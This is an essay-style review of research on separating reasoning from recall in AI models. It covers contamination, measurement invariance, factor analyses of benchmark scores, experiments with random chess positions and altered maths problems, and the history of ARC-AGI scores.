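In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted parts of a Wechsler adult battery, a clinical test, for models from around 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension but 81 for perceptual reasoning, which includes matrix puzzles. Every other model scored below the first percentile in perceptual reasoning. The researchers then wrote harder tests, including a set of algebra puzzles about balanced scales in both text and picture form. Successive Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, came close to mastering the text form but improved more slowly on the pictures.

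*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar split in tests of ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on Raven-type puzzles. The best models matched or beat people on text puzzles, though only nine people were tested per answer format. Models generally did worse on image puzzles. Scores also depended on the answer format. On the same text puzzles, GPT-5 scored 54% when it chose from eight options and 60.5% when it wrote its own answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5%.

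A low score is therefore also ambiguous. A model that fails a picture puzzle may reason badly, or it may not see that one of the figures has a tail. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the older models' weaknesses are little evidence of what the best systems can do today, but scores are still hard to interpret.

### How a score can rise without reasoning on the spot

Training data can be contaminated to several degrees. The earlier matrix puzzle, whose answer was a hexagon with five dots and a tail, can illustrate them.

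In the simplest case, someone posts that puzzle on a forum with its solution, and a developer trains a model on the page. The model can then give the answer without looking for any rules. A tester could check for this by showing the model only the first row of the grid, which is not enough to solve the puzzle. If the model still describes the right figure, it was very probably trained on the puzzle.

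A near-duplicate is harder to catch. Suppose the forum post has triangles, squares and pentagons where the test has circles, hexagons and stars, and stripes where the test has dots. A search of the training data for the test item would find nothing, but a model that had stored the posted version would only need to swap the names. Models sometimes seem to rely on familiar wording. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed scores.

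Training data can also help a solver if it contains a solution template but no puzzles. A test-preparation guide might advise readers to take one feature at a time and check whether it stays the same, increases in steps, or appears exactly twice in each row. The last hint reveals the hardest part of the hexagon puzzle. Without that rule, BETTERAVEN performed only at the median student's level. A solver with the template still has to apply it, but doesn't have to discover that such rules exist.

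Finally, a developer can write a program that generates puzzles with their answers and train a model on thousands of them. Suppose each figure has three features and each feature follows one of five rules. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of rules, so 10,000 random puzzles would cover each combination about 80 times. Keeping the test puzzles secret would not help if they used the same rules, because the model would have already practiced every combination, even if the drawings were new. The same worry applies to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

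This kind of training takes little human effort because a computer can mark the answers. The marks can serve as a verifiable reward, a training signal that comes from an automatic check. Webb and colleagues mention earlier neural networks that were trained on datasets of up to millions of problems. Haznitrama and colleagues, who generate their text matrices with a program, suggest that their benchmark could help to improve models. If developers used it this way, it would become a worse test of fluid intelligence.

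Not all of this should count as cheating. A stored answer helps only with the puzzle it belongs to, but practice on thousands of puzzles might teach a general habit, such as checking one feature at a time, that helps with quite different problems. To find out whether the model has learned such a habit, we would have to test it on puzzles with rules the generator never used, which is roughly what controlled experiments try to do.

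### Practice and the Flynn effect

Human scores can also rise without much change in the underlying ability. People who take a reasoning test a second time usually score a few IQ points higher, and coaching can add more, because they have learned which kinds of rule come up and how to pace themselves. A keen human test-taker might practise on a few hundred matrix puzzles, so a model trained on 10,000 could gain far more from practice than the test's designers planned for.

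The Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, shows the same problem in whole populations. A commonly quoted rate is about three points per decade. Over a hundred years that is 30 points, so the average person at the start would have an IQ of about 70 by the norms at the end. A score that low today can lead to an assessment for intellectual disability, and it is very hard to believe that half the population once needed one. Oddly, some of the largest gains were on tests like Raven's, which were designed to depend least on schooling.

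Some of the rise may be a real gain in fluid ability, for example because children were better fed. But longer schooling and more everyday experience with abstract symbols probably also made the puzzles more familiar. If so, Raven's test could correctly rank people by fluid ability within the 1930 group and within the 1990 group, but still give misleading comparisons between the two groups.

### Measurement invariance

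In psychology, a test has measurement invariance across two groups if it measures the same thing in both. A maths exam with long word problems in English, for instance, mostly measures maths among native speakers but partly measures English among recent immigrants. *Position* (2025), which argues for replacing human tests with AI-specific ones, points out that comparisons between populations are not valid without measurement invariance.

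In the usual simple model, the result on item *i* is

*x<sub>i</sub>* = *τ<sub>i</sub>* + *λ<sub>i</sub>* *ξ* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*

where *ξ* is the ability that nobody can observe directly, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the item depends on it, *τ<sub>i</sub>* is the expected result when *ξ* is zero, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is noise. A strong form of invariance requires the same values in both groups. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only the same *λ<sub>i</sub>*.

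Suppose, as an invented example, that people score 20 + 6*ξ* on average on a whole test, where *ξ* is ability in standard deviations from the human average. A family of models that has practised heavily on such puzzles scores 32 + *ξ*. A person with 32 points then has an ability of 2, which corresponds to an IQ of 130, while a model with 32 points has an ability of 0, or an IQ of 100. The human norms can also underrate a model. If a later model in the family reached an ability of 4, it would score 36, which corresponds to an ability of only 2.7 by those norms.

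Digit span tests probably measure different abilities in people and language models. The tester reads out a list of digits and the person repeats it, which shows how much the person can hold in mind. A language model given the list as text can still refer to it while answering. Several of the models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested reached the maximum score of 150 on working memory, but the digit tasks presumably measured how accurately they could copy and rearrange text.

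Most of the direct evidence comes from questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. People who agree with a statement such as "I am talkative" tend to disagree with its opposite, and the correlations between the two kinds of item were negative, from −0.69 to −0.82. In the models they were positive, from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed with one kind also tended to agree with the other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) lists further failures, including scores that shift by 5% to 20% when the same item appears in another language. Because these results concern personality and attitudes, they show that invariance between people and models can fail badly, but not that it fails for matrix puzzles.

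One clue to whether a reasoning test measures the same thing in models and people is whether the same things are difficult for both. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models with people on matrix puzzles, a search task and a card-sorting task. Eight of the models showed either no correlation or a negative correlation with the human pattern of difficulty. The correlations for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as those between people. The human group was small, so these results only suggest that the mismatch can shrink as models improve. Even a perfect match would not establish invariance, because two solvers can find the same puzzles hard for different reasons.

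### Do knowledge and reasoning separate in models' scores?

Factor analysis helped psychologists distinguish fluid from crystallized ability, so several groups have applied it to AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The groups disagree on how many abilities there are.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. This looks like some support for a separate reasoning ability, but the analysis found no knowledge factor to distinguish it from. One test of factual knowledge grouped with comprehension and another with reasoning. The statistical fit was also poor, as the researchers acknowledge.

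Larger samples mostly produce a single general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models. They concluded that the models showed achievement, which is close to crystallized intelligence, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence. Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models. In data from the research group Epoch AI, the second component was borderline significant and did not separate knowledge from reasoning. According to the group's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, models that score high on this component tend to be good at acting as agents but bad at vision and perhaps at maths.

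Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the general factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 to early 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived in late 2024. A second factor then seemed to separate depth of search from breadth of recall, a distinction very close to that between fluid and crystallized ability. However, the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm anything.

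The largest study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), used the scores of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks to separate a general factor from whatever was specific to each benchmark. With every tenfold increase in model size, the general factor rose by 1.05 units on the study's scale. The part specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, rose by a further 0.52. The parts specific to two benchmarks classed as reasoning tests barely moved, at 0.07 and −0.05. But the general factor could itself include a lot of reasoning, and one of the two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions, which also require knowledge. The results therefore don't establish that bigger models know more but don't reason better.

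A more basic reason for caution is that model size and release date could explain the correlations in these studies, just as age explains why shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly in a group of children aged 4 to 14. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size, and found that it disappeared in an analysis that accounted for size separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations.

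Factor analysis of models' test scores has not clearly found separate knowledge and reasoning factors. This is weak evidence that the two are the same in models, because factor analysis can only separate abilities that vary independently among the test-takers. If every developer improves knowledge and reasoning together, the scores will show one factor, however different the underlying processes are.

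### Is reasoning just more stored knowledge?

All of this assumes that reasoning differs from using stored knowledge, which a sceptic could deny. Even the hexagon puzzle depends on counting and other methods that people have to learn. A language model's abilities likewise come from parameters adjusted during training. On this view, reasoning is the use of stored methods, and fluid intelligence is crystallized intelligence that applies widely. Krakauer describes a related psychological theory by Savi and colleagues, which treats intelligence as a growing network of facts and procedures.

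I think the sceptic is right that all reasoning draws on stored knowledge, but that doesn't make stored knowledge sufficient. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess has, in principle, all the information needed to work out the best move in any position. But they haven't memorised that move, and most people who know the rules will never find it.

The sceptic can answer that strong players have also learned how to search for moves. That is true, and the best reply is to treat novelty as a matter of degree. Suppose three people are asked for 47 × 86. One remembers that the answer is 4,042. Another has forgotten it but knows long multiplication. The third knows only how to add, and works out that adding up forty-seven 86s would give the answer, then that it is quicker to add up ten 86s and reuse the total. All three use stored knowledge, but it supplies less of the solution in each case.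 There is no sharp line between the second person and the third, but this is no more of a problem than it is for short and tall. Chollet's generalization difficulty expresses the same idea of degree as a fraction.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a study of the internals of language models, also places tasks on a continuum from retrieval to reasoning, according to how much intermediate transformation they need. The amount of transformation is reasonable to measure, but it isn't the same as novelty, since long multiplication takes many steps and is completely routine. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) warns that benchmark labels are only proxies, because many subjects mix recall with inference.

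If novelty is a matter of degree, we can't say how new a problem is for a model without knowing what the model has already learned, and developers seldom publish their training data. The shuffled alphabets suggest a partial solution. An alphabet with 20 letters out of place is surely less familiar to a model than one with two, even though nobody knows exactly how often the normal alphabet appeared in its training data. A tester can therefore plot accuracy against the number of displaced letters and see how fast it falls. People need to take the same altered problems, because the model's accuracy could also fall if the problems had become harder for everyone.

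## Which experiments separate reasoning from recall, and what did they find?

The shuffled alphabets made stored knowledge less useful while leaving the task much the same. Most experiments that try to separate reasoning from recall do the same with other materials. Some researchers instead ask a model the same question with and without time to reason, or examine its internal activity as it processes text.

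### Distance from known chess games

Chess has a single set of rules but about 10<sup>43</sup> possible positions, and people have played only a tiny fraction of them. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to vary how familiar a problem was without having to know what was in any model's training data. They made three sets of 500 positions:

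- Known openings: each position occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. Models have very probably met these positions in training, along with advice on what to play.
- Random play: a program made ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position. The researchers kept only positions missing from the database. These are new, but many pieces still stand where they would in a real game.
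- Random placement: a program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Few of these positions could arise between people who were trying to win.

Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name one move. Stockfish, an engine much stronger than any person, then estimated, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), how much the move had worsened the player's position. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. Pleiss and colleagues capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned illegal moves that maximum.

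| Average loss and share of illegal moves | Known openings | Random play | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

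The GPT figures come from a test of a second move notation, which made little difference to the results. Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. In the Ruy López, a standard opening, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose a reply with an established name. In a randomly placed position with White in check, it proposed a knight capture that left White in check. The GPT models' legal moves on random placements were no better than random ones unless the model had time to reason.

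Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and a person who knows them should only become slower in an unfamiliar one. But the player to move was in check in 54% of the random placements and only 0.4% of the known openings, and a player in check may only make moves that end the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 broke the rules in 21.9% of the random placements with a check and 0.9% of those without one, so mishandled checks account for nearly all of its illegal moves.

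Unfamiliarity may still have made the checks harder to deal with. GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the 17 random-play positions with a check, which would have had less than a 2% chance of happening if its illegal-move rate were 21.9%. But a check may also be harder to escape when the pieces stand on random squares. For weaker models, the problem extended beyond checks. When GPT-4o was not in check, its illegal-move rate still rose from 33% with random play to 52% with random placement.

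The quality of the moves is harder to interpret, because strange positions may just be more difficult. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a specialised engine, with two seconds per move. It never broke the rules, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets, roughly a fourteenfold difference. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss was about 16 times as high on random placements as on known openings. Since a specialised engine shows a similar ratio, a ratio of that size doesn't show that a system can't play chess.

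Pleiss and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memory. They calculate that every 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5% on known openings but only 3.8% on random placements. This comparison is misleading because GPT-5 wrote about five times as much about the random placements, and the total reductions were similar, at 77% for known openings and 65% for random placements. Dividing by length makes reasoning look less effective on harder positions, where GPT-5 thinks longer, as a person would.

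They also find that progress has been slowest on unfamiliar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the loss fell by 70% on known openings and by 6% on random placements. However, these figures are for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and moderate reasoning cut the loss on random placements by a further 65%.

Nobody has tested people on these positions, and chess players also rely on familiar patterns, so we don't know how much worse people would do. Pleiss and colleagues suggest comparing rare but reachable positions with the same material and the same number of legal moves, which would remove some of the other differences. A limit on answer length also cut off 40% of Claude's answers on random placements. Without those answers, its rate of illegal moves falls from 72% to 54%.

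The study gives good evidence that familiarity matters a great deal when a model answers quickly. But with moderate reasoning, GPT-5 found a legal move in 88% of positions that it had almost certainly never seen. Its legal moves lost an average of 186 centipawns, compared with 537 with minimal reasoning. It can't have remembered those positions, although it may have remembered tactics that apply to them.

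### Familiar problems with new names and numbers

A simpler way to make stored answers useless is to change the details of a problem. Suppose a model has memorised that Ana has 39 pencils left after buying 4 boxes of 12 and giving away 9. If the question now asks how many pens Kofi has left after buying 7 boxes of 15 and giving away 16, the model has to work through the same steps to get the new answer, 89.

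The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics questions, into templates and filled in each one in 50 ways. The paper reported that 25 language models consistently did worse on the new versions, and suggested that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with 20 of those models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The 5,000 new questions all come from only 100 problems, and the comparison uses just one answer to each original. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would usually score between about 72% and 88% on 100 questions, so a gap of a few points could be luck.

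Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which make arithmetic errors more likely. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried. The models are old and many are small, and the tests could have missed a small drop. Still, the original result now only weakly supports the general claim that language models can't reason.

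Later researchers have made more varied changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each at several strengths. The stronger models mostly handled new formats and wording but did badly on questions that have no valid answer, especially those with an impossible premise. For example, the pencil problem could be changed so that Ana gives away 60 of her 48 pencils. A model that answers −12 has carried out the usual steps even though they no longer make sense. That looks like overuse of a stored method, but it could also come from training that rewards a model for always giving an answer.

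The errors do not seem to come mainly from arithmetic. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares a model that reasons in words with methods that have it write code for the calculation. The model did school arithmetic reliably in words, and a code-writing method did worst when names and numbers were changed. If the model misreads the problem, its code will perform the wrong calculation.

*GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a way to change a problem's meaning while keeping its final answer. Researchers then don't have to work out new answers, but the test is worse at detecting recall, because a model that had memorised the old answer would still be right. *LPDS* (2026) uses GSM-Symbolic to make problems harder without changing their logic. Its templates came from a public website, so developers could also train on them.

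Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, extended the idea from short sums to whole documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. They also wrote rules to keep the text coherent, so that invented numbers of dead and injured, for example, still add up to the total. Nine models then answered 12 questions about each real article and about ten invented versions of it.

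All nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped by 7.0 percentage points. The largest drop for any model was 15.7 points, on questions that needed inference other than arithmetic or working with dates.

If the models had recalled stored facts instead of reasoning, their wrong answers should often have been the true facts about the real topic. They rarely were, so familiarity must have helped in some other way. GPT-OSS-20B's score also dropped by 7.0 points on simpler questions, where the text stated the answer and the model only had to find it. This suggests that invented names may make a document harder to read, in which case much of the drop on the reasoning questions may have little to do with reasoning.

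### One hidden rule, many instances

A model that solves the problem about Kofi probably already knew how to solve such problems. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses problems in which the model also has to find the rule. Its benchmark, DRE-Bench, has 36 tasks in the format of the ARC-AGI puzzles. The model sees a few pairs of number grids, before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid.

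For each task, the researchers wrote one program that generates grids and another that works out the correct result. In one task, a shape moves right by a distance that the generator can set from 1 to 30 cells. Memorising one instance doesn't help with the next. Yang and colleagues argue that a model that has understood the rule should also stay accurate as the instances get more complex.

They sorted the tasks into four levels, based on a psychological theory of how hard different rules are to discover. These are the average percentages of exactly correct grids for four of the models:

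| Level | Examples of rules | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Size, number, shape | 51 | 59 | 62 | 58 |
| Spatial | Movement, rotation, symmetry | 10 | 58 | 59 | 63 |
| Sequential | Sorting, categories, planning | 8 | 44 | 29 | 36 |
| Conceptual | Gravity, reflection, expansion | 0 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Training a model to reason seemed to help. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 29% on the spatial level, while Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer, scored 2%. But Claude 3.7, run without extended reasoning, beat all the reasoning models on the sequential level. Most models could handle only the simplest planning tasks and failed once a task needed two steps. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

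Claude 3.7 got 95% of grids right when shapes moved down but only 44% when they moved right. DeepSeek-R1's scores were much closer, at 94.5% and 85%. Claude probably understood both movements but had trouble keeping track of columns in a grid written out as rows of numbers.

The same problem affects the argument about complexity. A person who understands a rule perfectly will make more mistakes when sorting twelve objects than when sorting three, so falling accuracy doesn't prove that a model has missed the rule. Steady accuracy doesn't prove that the model reasoned its way to the rule either. Rotation and symmetry are familiar ideas, so the model may only have to recognise them, as BETTERAVEN did with its list. The conceptual level also tests knowledge, because Yang and colleagues designed it to require scientific concepts.

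### Answering at once and after thinking

Instead of changing the question, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, changed how the model answered. They gave 15 open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and from two smaller tests, one in mathematics and one in medicine. In the fast condition, a model had to reply with a single letter. In the slow condition, it reasoned at length first. Like the essay that defined fluid intelligence as the gain from thinking, the researchers credit the fast answers to knowledge and any improvement to reasoning, but they also split the gain in two:

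reasoning gain = errors corrected − right answers spoiled

On MMLU, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 60.3% when it answered fast and 65.7% after reasoning. Reasoning corrected 40.0% of its wrong answers (15.9% of all questions). It also changed 17.3% of its right answers to wrong ones (10.4% of all questions), an effect Yang and colleagues call overthinking.

The gain depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the 15 models, it was 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but −1.4 in history and −3.0 in political science. We would expect roughly this pattern if fast answers came mostly from memory, because thinking longer about a date you never learned seldom helps.

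Even so, the split between knowledge and reasoning is an assumption of the method, not a finding. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to choose the number of ways a mathematics department can assign 20 courses to 10 professors, two each. It picked the right formula, 20!/2<sup>10</sup>, in the fast condition, so the method counts the answer as knowledge. The model may have remembered a similar problem, but it could also have ruled out the less plausible options or done some of the working inside the network before it produced the letter. The method can also count recall as reasoning, because writing about a topic can help a model remember a fact.

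The method also assumes that slow thinking starts from the fast answer and adjusts it. But the prompt for slow thinking doesn't contain the fast answer, so a model may have approached the question in a completely different way.

A good part of what looks like overthinking in small models could be guessing. A model that guessed at random among four options both times would appear to correct 25% of its wrong answers and would change 75% of its right answers to wrong ones. The smallest Llama model corrected 29% of its wrong answers and changed 53% of its right ones to wrong ones.

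The gain also shrinks as a model's fast answers improve. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters gained only 1.3 points, but its fast answers were already 81.1% correct. It corrected 38.1% of its errors, almost the same share as the 8-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models improve more in knowledge than in reasoning, but this is partly because larger models have fewer errors left to correct.

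They also compared two models' internal activity in the two conditions. The lower layers behaved similarly and the higher layers differed. They interpret this as knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But the models had to answer with a single letter in one condition and an essay in the other, and the higher layers are closer to the output, so they would probably differ anyway.

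### Looking inside the model

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* examines models as they read and answer normally. The researchers sorted 24 benchmarks into those that mainly require facts and those that mainly require reasoning, and tested 16 models on them. They took internal measurements across all 24 benchmarks for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and more detailed ones on four benchmarks for three models of similar size.

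One measurement was sparsity, the share of values in a layer that are close to zero when the model reaches the end of a question. Sparsity differed between benchmarks, but the differences shrank when the researchers added the word "Answer:" to the end of every question. The new ranking of the benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.37 with the old one. With or without the added word, sparsity did not differ significantly between the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. It seems to have depended largely on how the questions ended, and the researchers decline to draw conclusions from it.

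Researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's internal state before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and by 11 points on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. For the other two models, probes hardly beat this baseline on either of the two reasoning benchmarks.

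This fits the idea that a model retrieves a fact while it reads the question but has to work out a calculation in writing. Differences in difficulty could also explain much of the result, since a probe can't find an answer that the model doesn't have. Qwen2.5-7B gets about 95% of SciQ questions right but about 40% on BioMixQA, the other knowledge benchmark. On BioMixQA the probe beat the baseline by 22 points, not much more than the 18 points on LogiQA, a test of logic.

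Asking models to write out their reasoning had a clearer effect. It raised the average score on the reasoning benchmarks for 14 of the 16 models, with a median gain of 3.6 points. On the knowledge benchmarks, nine models improved and the median gain was 0.1 points.

The researchers also changed the answer options for six of the models. When they added "none of the above" as an extra wrong option, accuracy fell by a median of 1.2 points. When they removed the correct option, so that "none of the above" became the right answer, accuracy fell by 34.6 points. Written reasoning reduced the drop for some models but did not remove it. Many of the models' right answers evidently depended on seeing the correct option in the list.

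This is a useful warning about multiple-choice scores, but it doesn't separate recall from reasoning very well. A model that firmly remembered the right answer could reject the other options as easily as one that had worked it out. The models may have chosen the closest option, or learned that "none of the above" is rarely right.

This study did not test whether changing something inside the network changes the answer, so none of these measurements shows what causes an answer.

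### Invented prequels to novels

Most tests of fluid reasoning use grids, numbers or symbols. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to test it in ordinary language. They had two language models write short prequels for characters in 13 novels. The task is to judge whether each prequel is consistent with the book. In one, a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learns magical techniques for marching faster. Nothing in the plot rules this out, but the novel is largely realistic and no general in it uses magic, so the correct answer is that the prequel is inconsistent.

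The benchmark has 795 prequels, and people who knew the books well labelled them. Yu and colleagues argue that it tests fluid intelligence because the prequels are new and a reader needs little knowledge beyond the story. They estimate that 88% of the items require evidence from more than one part of the book.

Three other readers judged 100 of the prequels and got 82% right. On the same items, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 68.7%. The gap was wider when a right answer counted only if the reasoning was also valid, with people scoring 79% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43%. An OpenAI research tool that could search the web got 63% of the answers right, 51% with valid reasoning. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier.

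Checking the model's reasons is the best part of the design. With only two possible answers, a model can be right half the time by luck, and the score alone wouldn't show that it was guessing.

PRELUDE's claim to measure fluid intelligence is less convincing. Some items depend on a single fact. In one prequel, for example, Eustace Scrubb, a character in the Narnia books, is born in London, but in the novel he is born in Cambridge. More importantly, Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved its 68.7% without being given any text from the books. When the researchers gave it relevant passages, its score dropped to 63.3%. Its best result therefore depended on what it remembered of the novels. The human readers had a similar advantage, since they judged only books they already knew. PRELUDE tests whether someone can draw new conclusions from a story they know, which takes reasoning, but it doesn't separate that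 reasoning from how well they know the story.

### Does any method isolate reasoning?

The experiments agree most clearly that models do better on familiar material. They also suggest that looking up stored answers explains only a small part of this advantage. Models in *MemoReason* rarely fell back on the real facts, the stronger models coped with reworded school problems, and GPT-5 could usually find a legal move on a board nobody had played on before. Most of the advantage must come from something more general, such as stored methods or better reading of familiar kinds of text.

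The comparison of fast and slow answers and the tracing study also both found that written reasoning helps most in subjects like mathematics and does little for factual questions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies relied heavily on multiple-choice exams and on fairly small open models, several from the same families, and so could share the same mistakes.

None of these methods isolates reasoning. Changing the names and numbers in a problem makes stored answers useless, but the model can still use a stored method. Hiding the rule reduces recall further because the model has to work out which method applies, though it may have seen the rule before. Random chess positions probably reduce the share of recall the most, but they also change the kind of problem. Timing the answer doesn't reduce recall at all and relies on the assumption that recall happens first.

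To do better, researchers would have to control what a model learns. Pleiss and colleagues point out that this is feasible only with small models that researchers train themselves, and such models may not behave like the largest ones.

Even an experiment that cleanly separated reasoning from recall would not show whether a machine reasons better than people. Leela almost certainly plays better than any person on every set of positions, even though its average loss varied about fourteenfold between sets. A machine can therefore do much worse on unfamiliar problems and still be superhuman on them, and one that does only slightly worse may be poor at both kinds.

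## What do the ARC grid puzzles measure, and how did machines come to solve them?

Most of the experiments above altered material that models already knew, but people write each of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles around its own rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular puzzle. Solving one takes only knowledge that nearly everyone has. Machines did badly on the puzzles for about five years. Then, in roughly two and a half years, the best scores rose from a third on the first version to more than 90% on a harder one.

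### A puzzle, worked through

DRE-Bench borrowed its format from these puzzles: the solver works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of input and output grids, typically three, and applies it to a new input. In ARC the whole output grid has to be correct, in at most two attempts. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a language model usually receives as numbers. In this invented task, dots are empty cells:

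```
Example 1             |   Example 2             |   Test
2 . . .     . . . .   |   . 4 . .     . . . .   |   6 . . 8
. . 3 .  →  . . . .   |   . 4 . .  →  . 4 . .   |   . . 7 .  →  ?
. . . .     2 . 3 .   |   . . . 1     . 4 . 1   |   6 . . .
```

The first example fits a rule that coloured cells fall to the bottom, but it also fits a rule that copies each column's colour into the bottom row. The second example rules out copying, because both 4s remain in the output, one on top of the other. If cells fall, the 7 and the 8 in the test land on the bottom row, and the upper 6 comes to rest on the lower one.

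Both examples also fit a rule in which all cells of one colour move as a single piece. Under that rule, neither 6 would move, because one is already on the floor. Most people would probably prefer the first answer. Some real tasks are ambiguous too. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a critique of the benchmark's human scores, notes that this is partly why the designers allow two attempts.

To solve the puzzle, a person has to see a coloured cell as an object that still exists after it moves. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the priors that the tasks assume, along with others Chollet chose, such as counting and basic geometry. Psychologists call these concepts core knowledge, and children typically have them before the age of four. The tasks require no language or facts about the world.

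*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes how the designers divided the first version. They published 400 easy training tasks, which teach the format and core concepts, and 400 harder evaluation tasks. They held back another 200. Half form a set for testing commercial models, which is only semi-private because the puzzles have to pass through the model developer's servers and could leak. The other half form a private set for contest entries that run offline.

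An ARC score is the share of tasks solved. Unlike Chollet's formula, it doesn't divide by priors and experience. Nothing limits what a system may have learned beforehand, so a high score is evidence of fluid intelligence only to the extent that the puzzles are new to that system.

### Scores on the first version

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks by program search. Program search tries out combinations of simple operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, on the examples and keeps any that give the right outputs. Over the next four years developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best ARC score in early 2024 was still only about 34%.

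Progress came when systems began to adapt to each puzzle while solving it. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* (Trelis) reports that in mid-2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached about 50% by having GPT-4o write Python programs for the tasks. ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the contests, reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition. The team that scored 55.5% did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training, meaning they trained their model further on each puzzle's examples.

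In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on the semi-private set, at an estimated $200 per task. With much more test-time compute it scored 88%, at an estimated $20,000 per task, or about $2 million for 100 tasks. The higher score was the first by any system to beat the nominal human baseline. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released was weaker and scored 53% at its medium setting.

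### How version 2 differs

By then the designers had found several faults in the first version. Between them, the 2020 entries had solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search, so computing power could substitute for reasoning on about half the test. Contestants had also received around 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks over four contests. Each score revealed very little, but together they allowed teams to tune their systems to those tasks.

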